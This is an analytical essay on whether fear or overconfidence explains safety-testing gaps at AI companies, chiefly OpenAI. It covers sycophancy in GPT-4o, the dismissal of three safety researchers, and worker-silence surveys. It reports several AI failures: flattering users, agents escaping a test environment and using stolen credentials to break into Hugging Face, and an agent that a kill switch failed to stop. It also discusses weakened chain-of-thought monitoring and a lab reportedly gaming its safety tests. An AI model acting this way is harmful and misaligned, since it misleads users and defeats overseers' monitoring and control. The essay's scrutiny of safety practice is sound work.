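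The two accounts could both be true if the testers described the behaviour without calling it sycophancy. If they were already using that word, OpenAI's review made their warning sound vaguer than it was. The company had a motive to do that, while the employees were speaking with hindsight. The dated Slack messages would show whether the testers used the word, and legal proceedings may eventually make those messages public. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI about sycophancy as part of an investigation, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. In October 2026 eight states sued the company, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

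### Did fear play a part?

Neither OpenAI's review nor the Times article contains evidence that fear kept anyone quiet about the April update. The testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the release, and neither source mentions a penalty for raising them. Fear is also a poor explanation for the missing test, since employees had openly discussed sycophancy and, according to the Times, were already working on tests for it.

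Some of the Times's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs if they were caught talking to reporters, at a time when OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. An employee can have that fear and still feel free to criticise a model in front of colleagues.

There is a little more evidence that haste caused the gap in testing. Georgetown Law cites the Financial Times, which reported about two weeks before the release that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. However, neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times describes a deadline that left no time to test for sycophancy. Low priority is the more likely cause. OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus", because it had seen less such use a year earlier.

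That excuse is only partly convincing. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then working on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees debated the dangers of AI companions in memos and on Slack. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

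### How overruling could lead to silence

Testers who are repeatedly overruled could still stop raising concerns because they believe it is futile. This is an inference, and neither the review nor the Times article shows it happening at OpenAI.

A hypothetical tester risks no penalty for raising concerns. Writing up a concern takes her an afternoon, which she values at 1 point, and changing a release is worth 10 points to her, so she writes if she thinks her chance of success is above one in ten. She estimates that chance from her record, which so far is one success in four attempts. If managers overrule her six more times, her estimate falls to one in ten and the effort breaks even. After the seventh time, it falls to one in eleven and she stops.

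OpenAI's testers may already have had reason to feel discouraged. Florida's lawsuit against the company alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its original release in 2024, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges much the same. Neither filing proves the allegation, but employees who believed it could reasonably have expected a warning to achieve less.

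The aftermath of the April release may have had the opposite effect, because OpenAI publicly admitted that its testers had been right. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users. He said employees approached him afterwards to offer help. These employees evidently did not think the subject was hopeless, although helping with a project that management has already approved is much easier than opposing a launch.

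### What OpenAI promised and what changed

In its May 2025 review, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Its most important commitment was to block a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

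The first of these promises had a measurable result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a safety report published in August with the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. It included a sycophancy test on fixed conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

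These figures come from OpenAI and have a weakness similar to that of the April trials. The company had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The online commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* agreed that the reduction in blatant flattery was a large improvement, but worried that training against flattery would eventually make it harder to notice. Some outside evidence also shows improvement, though in a related ability. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

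OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. According to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

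Commercial pressure to please users grew. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman later called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. User signals had contributed to the April failure, though a company can use them without overweighting them.

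OpenAI's progress on sycophancy has since become harder for outsiders to follow. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for a new default model, gives no sycophancy score. The safety section of *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August report on that model's successors, doesn't give one either. Both sections instead describe simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

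The August 2026 release also tested the promise about blocking. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

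OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the company had checked for harmful answers in the trials instead of relying on popularity. It also published the bad result. Even so, it again let a favourable user trial outweigh a warning from another test, which is hard to reconcile with what it had promised.

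According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", tests of behaviour that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. The card ties these safeguards to the model's ability to hack and to act on its own, so they are weak evidence that a tester's unease about flattery would now stop a release.

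## OpenAI's exit agreements and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Nothing published suggests that OpenAI punished the employees who doubted its April 2025 update. In two other episodes, its staff had stronger reasons to be afraid. Until May 2024, the company let departing employees keep their shares only if they promised not to criticise it. Around the start of October 2026, it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate one of its worst failures.

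### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI paid employees partly in shares that vested, or became theirs, over time. Vested shares often made up most of a person's total pay. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), employees who left could keep these shares only if they signed very broad confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts.

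The practice went back to at least 2019. Anyone who had signed could hardly complain about it, since complaining would have meant criticising OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He then described the agreements to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who made them public in May.

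OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Sam Altman said that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". This dealt with the threat to cancel shares, but former employees also needed to be able to sell them. The shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended on sales that OpenAI arranged, from which it could exclude critics. The essayist Gwern, an outside commentator, wrote that as of July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to bar people from selling.

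Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise also left it and every other AI company legally free to write similar agreements in future. A court might well refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but fear of a lawsuit can keep people quiet long before a court rules. For example, a hypothetical former tester has vested shares worth $1 million and sees a 2% chance of losing them if she describes a test the company skipped. Speaking up has an expected cost to her of $20,000, while any benefit goes to the product's users.

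The agreements mattered after an employee had failed to propose a test or report its result, when a former employee might have been the only person able to tell the public about the testing gap. They do not explain why the employee failed to act, because they bound people who had already left.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They also argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024).

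Some of the signatories said they feared retaliation, given the industry's record. They called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. For example, a tester might find that a model can plan a devastating cyberattack and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Releasing the model could still be legal, in which case a law that protects only people who report crimes would not protect the tester.

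The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed. The last request is the hardest to grant because it would let an employee decide when the other methods had failed, and because information about a model's dangers may also help a competitor build its own model. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that a law without limits could let disgruntled employees give trade secrets to rivals.

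OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer complained that the signatories had called the company reckless but given few details. The lack of detail is weak evidence for either side, because the agreements may have silenced the signatories or the signatories may have had little to reveal.

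Two earlier dismissals may also have worried staff. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave a different account in an interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo about protecting the company's models from espionage, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and received an official warning for sharing it. He also said that OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety before firing him.

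In September 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, asked the US Senate for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees" to make it safe for insiders to speak (Saunders, 2024). Two years later, OpenAI's researchers had an outside organisation to talk to, but they and the company disagreed about what they could say to it and how.

### METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

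In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Associated Press, 2026).

The little that is known about the period before the break-in points to haste rather than fear. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives cited reporting by The New York Times. According to that reporting, two employees warned executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, employees did raise the problem, and executives overruled them.

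OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in late August, they reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

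The investigators had only six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI originally allowed two and then invited the team back twice. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An employee who could tell them which records mattered was therefore especially valuable. OpenAI's main technical contact for the team was Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers it later fired.

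In an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access.

### A leak and three dismissals

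Korbak and another of the three, Mikita Balesni, were also trying to preserve a way of monitoring AI models. Since late 2024, OpenAI's models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. People can read these steps and sometimes catch a model preparing to do something harmful. Much of what is known about the Hugging Face break-in comes from the agents' chains of thought.

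The method works less well on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains why. A language model passes information through a series of layers before producing each piece of text. Astra sends some information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he too worried about this trend, but that Astra's computations were no more than about twice as deep as those of GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI had measured the problem and published the result, so this was not a testing gap. The researchers disagreed with the company about how much further it should go.

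In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the technique used in Astra. OpenAI began investigating the source. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had been talking to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

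The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each posted an account of what the company had told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment to the Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. |
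| Mikita Balesni, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property. | The same comment about Signal |
| Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. | It had no problem with the access itself. |

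OpenAI responded on 9 October with a statement, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

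OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described "a pattern of misconduct" but did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. These comments are hard to reconcile, because misconduct that went "beyond" the work with an evaluator presumably included some of that work. It is also odd that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email, if that access was the only reason it gave her for the dismissal. It may have objected to something she did with the email, but it has not said so, and she denies sharing it.

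### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Its public statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the case:

- what information each researcher mishandled, and who received it
- which written rule each of them broke, and whether OpenAI had explained how the rule applied to METR's investigators
- what the wider "breach of trust" was
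- whether other employees used Signal to talk to outside researchers and kept their jobs
- who decided on the dismissals, and whether that person had argued with the three about METR or the monitoring of models.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. If OpenAI published its replies, they could settle more of the dispute than anything the two sides have said so far, especially if they included documents from before the dismissals.

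### Retaliation, misconduct or a clumsy investigation

The researchers have a plausible case that OpenAI punished them for their views. Korbak had argued for giving METR more access, he and Balesni had opposed the direction the company was taking its models, and Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Unrelated violations by three outspoken safety researchers could all have come to light at once, but that would be a coincidence.

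A leak investigation would explain that coincidence, because investigators who search several people's phones and records may find different violations. OpenAI also had a legitimate secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, told its employees not to share the designs of its models.

OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so (Zvi Mowshowitz collected both posts). Wang had signed a July letter calling for slower AI development, along with more than a thousand other employees of AI companies, so her signature alone does not explain why OpenAI fired her.

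The disappearing messages are less incriminating than they may sound. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a researcher is a leaker, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers use disappearing messages. Finding them on the researcher's phone raises the chance only to about 14% (0.09 ÷ 0.63). The messages may still have broken a rule about approved channels, and they left no record that OpenAI could use to show what the researchers disclosed or that the researchers could use to prove their innocence.

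All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being the site's source. Balesni said that part of him wished the firings were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If that is what happened, investigators under pressure may have mistaken ordinary work with outsiders for something worse, and no one at OpenAI need have wanted to silence critics.

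The public evidence does not establish which account is true. OpenAI asked its staff to accept a serious accusation against three colleagues without telling the public, or apparently the three themselves, exactly what they were accused of doing.

### Why the motive may not matter to colleagues

A dismissal can have a chilling effect, discouraging other employees from speaking up, even if the employer had good reasons for it, because colleagues respond to what they think happened. Understanding AI argues that a company that had retaliated would have every incentive to deny it. OpenAI's staff can therefore learn little from its denial, since they would expect one whether or not the company had retaliated.

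Uncertainty about what researchers may share would be particularly harmful to work with evaluators. If a company has a clear rule, such as "never describe the design of a model", a researcher can follow it and talk freely about everything else. The three dismissed researchers said that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that employees no longer knew where they stood (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If they are right, a researcher at OpenAI could not tell which messages were safe to send.

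An employee's risk adds up over the course of an investigation. In a made-up case, an employee sends 200 messages to help an evaluator, and she thinks each has a one-in-1,000 chance of unknowingly breaking a rule. Her chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If she sends only the 20 messages she considers essential, it falls to about 2%. She has not hidden anything or disobeyed anyone, but the evaluator has lost 180 messages, one of which might have mentioned a test that nobody had run.

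Clear rules would reduce this problem whatever OpenAI's motive was. The fired researchers asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A detailed public explanation of the dismissals could also reassure other employees by showing them what to avoid, provided the reasons were good, but it might expose private matters or lead to a lawsuit.

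### Evidence of a chilling effect

The researchers said in their letter that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. There is little evidence of this from anyone else. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is more specific than the letter, but it is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance. Wang said she had heard that people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three.

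Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, publicly criticised the company. Mishkin warned staff at all AI laboratories that they could be fired at any moment. These reactions show how the story spread among people who know OpenAI, but not how its current staff behave. Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice, loyalty, or not knowing what had happened.

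Some outside testing continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the test and found several new vulnerabilities. The Journal reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The test is only weak evidence against a chilling effect, because the researchers may have finished most of the work before the dismissals.

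In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. That makes it less likely that the company fired the three researchers to end its work with METR, as they had feared, but it does not show that employees feel free to talk to the assessors. Under the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, an employee who is not on a pre-approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with the assessors without first involving OpenAI, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Head Topics. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but a frightened employee may not want the company to know about the request.

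As with Meta's research proposals, a before-and-after count would be better evidence. Here it would measure how often employees approached outside evaluators or raised problems unprompted. A change in the evaluators' access or workload could also alter that count, so a survey by an organisation that employees trust would help to separate the explanations.

### Robinson's rival explanation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time. His resignation has no known link to the firings. In an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he blamed overconfidence for the company's failures. He wrote that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

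Robinson described what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment" as trial and error, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent.

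Altman has long argued that releasing AI to the public is the safest way to develop it, because people find flaws while they can still be corrected. The argument is reasonable for small, reversible failures. The April 2025 update that flattered users was partly an example, since users noticed the fault at once and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Robinson objects that the argument weakens as the potential harm grows. If better safeguards halve the chance of a serious failure but more capable models make each failure ten times as harmful, the expected harm still rises fivefold.

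Robinson recommended learning from aviation and nuclear engineering, which add layers of protection so that no single fault or human error leads to disaster. He said AI companies were working with far less redundancy and rigour, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports. He also called for new scientific methods to ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones.

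OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It said it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The House Democrats' letter provides some evidence of this. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight is in place. But a pause after a break-in also fits Robinson's accusation that the company acted only once a problem had appeared.

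If fear were the cause, employees would not mention a missing test, whereas under his explanation, overconfidence, they would mention it and managers would answer that they can fix any problem later. The warning before the Hugging Face break-in and the decision to overrule the testers in April 2025 both fit his explanation better. Protecting employees from retaliation would not have changed what managers decided in either case if they had remained as confident.

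Robinson is one former employee, and his essay makes an argument about culture rather than studying particular tests. But his job gave him an unusually good view of what the company had tested before each launch. California made a similar, still unproven allegation in a lawsuit filed in November, accusing OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

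According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a fundamental change, but felt that the company's pace made this next to impossible. He apparently left because he did not expect to change anything, and he did not say he had been afraid to try.

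## How common silence is among technology workers

The cases at Google, Meta and OpenAI became public because a product failed conspicuously or an employee decided to talk, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Nobody outside the company hears about a tester who keeps quiet about a fault that users never notice, and the news rarely covers a nervous tester who speaks up and gets a manager to fix the problem. Surveys and interviews can reach some of these people. The surveys that report a figure range from about 30% to 82%, and much of the difference probably comes from asking different questions of different groups.

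### The 82% figure

The highest figure comes from a survey that Movchan Agency conducted and published on its blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

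The 82% figure covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, though the article's headline mentions only safety. An employee who said nothing while a colleague exaggerated how well a model writes code would count, even if nobody's safety was at stake. Such cases may be common, since nearly one in four respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

The reported result also has no time limit, so it counts anyone who has ever kept quiet, and even a slight tendency to do so adds up over a career. Hypothetically, if every employee spoke up 95% of the time and had had 34 concerns worth raising in meetings, the chance that an employee had kept quiet at least once would be 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%, and the chance of more than once would be about 51%. Those numbers are close to the survey's. But a workforce in which half the employees nearly always keep quiet,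 and many of the others have done so once, could produce the same numbers and would be much worse at finding faults.

The wording also combines silence with one reason for it, fear. Employees who kept quiet because they expected no change would not belong in the 82%, so the figure cannot show whether fear is a more common reason for silence than futility. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews with MBA students, the belief that speaking up was futile was about as common as fear of retaliation.

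How well the figure represents people outside the survey depends on the size of the sample and, more importantly, on how respondents were recruited. For a random sample of 50, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, and for 1,000 it would be about 2. If the agency advertised a survey about AI safety, worried people were more likely to take part, and a larger sample would not correct for that. The sample may lean this way, since 72% of respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability work.

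The 82% figure can't be used as an estimate for the industry without the number of respondents, the recruitment method and the full questionnaire. On its own, it shows only that some AI workers report having kept quiet.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a much lower figure from a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. Fear of retaliation made 30% of employees feel unsafe about telling their company when an AI tool did something harmful or unethical. The figure probably comes from the survey that Fortune (2026) covered in April, in which Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence questioned 2,400 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Half of them were senior executives.

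These employees use AI at work and mostly do not build it, so their answers are weak evidence about testers at AI companies. Writer also asked whether people felt safe, and someone can feel unsafe without having anything to report. In the same survey, 28% had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. The most relevant group is employees who had both seen such an output and felt unable to report it. If the two answers were unrelated, that group would be about 8% of employees (0.28 × 0.30), but it could be anywhere from 0% to 28%.

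### A survey of six AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has designed a survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover the concerns employees could raise, the barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and where employees can disclose them. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

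An anonymous online survey attracts outsiders too, so AIWI has to check who works at these companies without learning anyone's identity. It recruits in ways that give some indication of a person's employer and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also watches for odd patterns in how people complete the form and removes contradictory answers afterwards.

These checks may put off the people AIWI most wants to hear from. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" near the top of its web page, but explains further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a researcher afraid of losing their job might still close the page after reading the second.

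Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This should encourage nervous people to take part, but it will make the results harder to interpret. If 30 of 100 respondents say they have kept quiet out of fear, 40 say they have not and 30 skip the question, the true share of the 100 who have kept quiet out of fear could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

AIWI also says it will not compare or rank the companies, so employees have less reason to flatter or attack their employer. But readers may not learn whether fear is concentrated at one of the six.

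### Interviews with ethics staff and engineers

A few dozen interviews can show why an employee might find it risky to raise a problem, but they can't establish what percentage of the industry stays silent. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people about the obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. Most had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, which ranged from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The researchers, three from Stanford and one from Google, found their interviewees at talks and conferences, on LinkedIn and through referrals.

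Hostility was not the main obstacle. The ethics staff described most product teams as agreeable, and one interviewee said that everyone claimed to be happy to help. But the company's leaders had not given the ethics staff the authority or resources to get their recommendations adopted, so they had to rely on persuasion. Three things made that difficult:

- The companies organised work around product launches, and teams could ignore advice that would delay one.
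- Managers rewarded results they could measure, while the benefit of preventing harm was hard to prove.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and knowledge that ethics staff depended on.

Ali and colleagues concluded that employees who spoke out against a potential harm took on significant personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

A tester can therefore have good reason to be afraid even if nobody at the company wants to punish critics. People see the delay she causes but not the scandal she prevents, and the manager who agreed that the test was worthwhile may have moved to another team by the time of her performance review.

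Workers may also stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, though these respondents were not product testers.

The main weakness of the study is that most people refused to take part or did not answer. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, about one in six. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy, and others gave no reason. Four interviewees refused to be recorded because they thought it might endanger their position. The refusals suggest that caution was widespread, but some people may have declined because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement, not because they were afraid.

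Raising problems is part of the job for ethics staff, but not for most software engineers. *It's about power* (2023), by David Gray Widder and colleagues, reports ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether an engineer's industry should exist. Many were about military uses, privacy, advertising or surveillance.

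Widder and colleagues found that the engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, although software engineers are relatively powerful employees. Their companies' incentives limited what they could do, as did the harm they would suffer from losing their jobs. Two engineers with the same concern and the same manager may behave differently because one has savings and the other has a mortgage and a visa that depends on the employer.

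The study asked people to describe ethical concerns they had, so it cannot show what share of engineers have such concerns or keep them to themselves. But these engineers had already recognised a problem, which weakens the idea that training people to recognise ethical problems would be enough.

### Fear and optimistic reports at Nokia

The research that comes closest to linking fear with a failed product is about Nokia, which dominated the mobile phone market in 2005 but had fallen far behind Apple and Google in smartphones by 2010. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, including top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts, for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016).

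They found that top managers at Nokia feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed middle managers to deliver without fully explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers feared their superiors and one another, so they passed less bad news upward. Top managers then believed that Nokia's technology was better than it was. They favoured products the company could release soon and neglected the long-term work that might have let it compete.

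A report can become misleading in this way without anyone suppressing it. For example, engineers might expect new software to be ten months late. If three managers in turn each reduce the reported delay by 30%, perhaps telling themselves that the engineers are pessimists, the top manager hears of a delay of about three and a half months.

The Nokia managers were reporting on the company's software, which is not a sensitive subject in the way that race or child safety is. When employees fear their superiors enough, even ordinary technical problems can apparently become dangerous to mention. Comparing reports of sensitive and ordinary failures may therefore not reveal fear, because testers in a company like this might hide both.

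The interviewees were explaining a famous failure in hindsight, and a middle manager may prefer to say "we were afraid to tell them" rather than "we did not know". Nokia also faced two very strong competitors and might have lost to them even if its managers had reported honestly. Vuori and Huy give a convincing account of how fear can distort what executives know, but they studied only one company, which is not enough to show how often this happens.

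### The Gladstone interviews

AI company employees described similar calculations well before the dismissals at OpenAI. In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department on the national security risks of advanced AI. Perrigo (2024) wrote in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that Gladstone's researchers had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The researchers did not name the employees or say which company each worked for.

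One employee described a lax approach to safety that came from a desire not to slow down. Another thought the company could not contain a system as capable as the one it expected to build. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people had considered going public but thought they would probably lose their influence over future decisions if they did.

The fear of losing influence is different from the fear of losing a job, and it may be stronger in people who care about safety. A safety researcher may keep quiet about a smaller mistake if she thinks that keeping her influence lets her prevent one serious mistake a year. This reasoning can be sound each time and still lead to years of silence, because a more important decision is always ahead.

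Gladstone also quoted someone with direct knowledge of one laboratory who believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass without making it safer. This is a testing gap because the people who approve the release learn very little from the result. But the source did not blame fear, and a company may game a test simply because it wants to pass.

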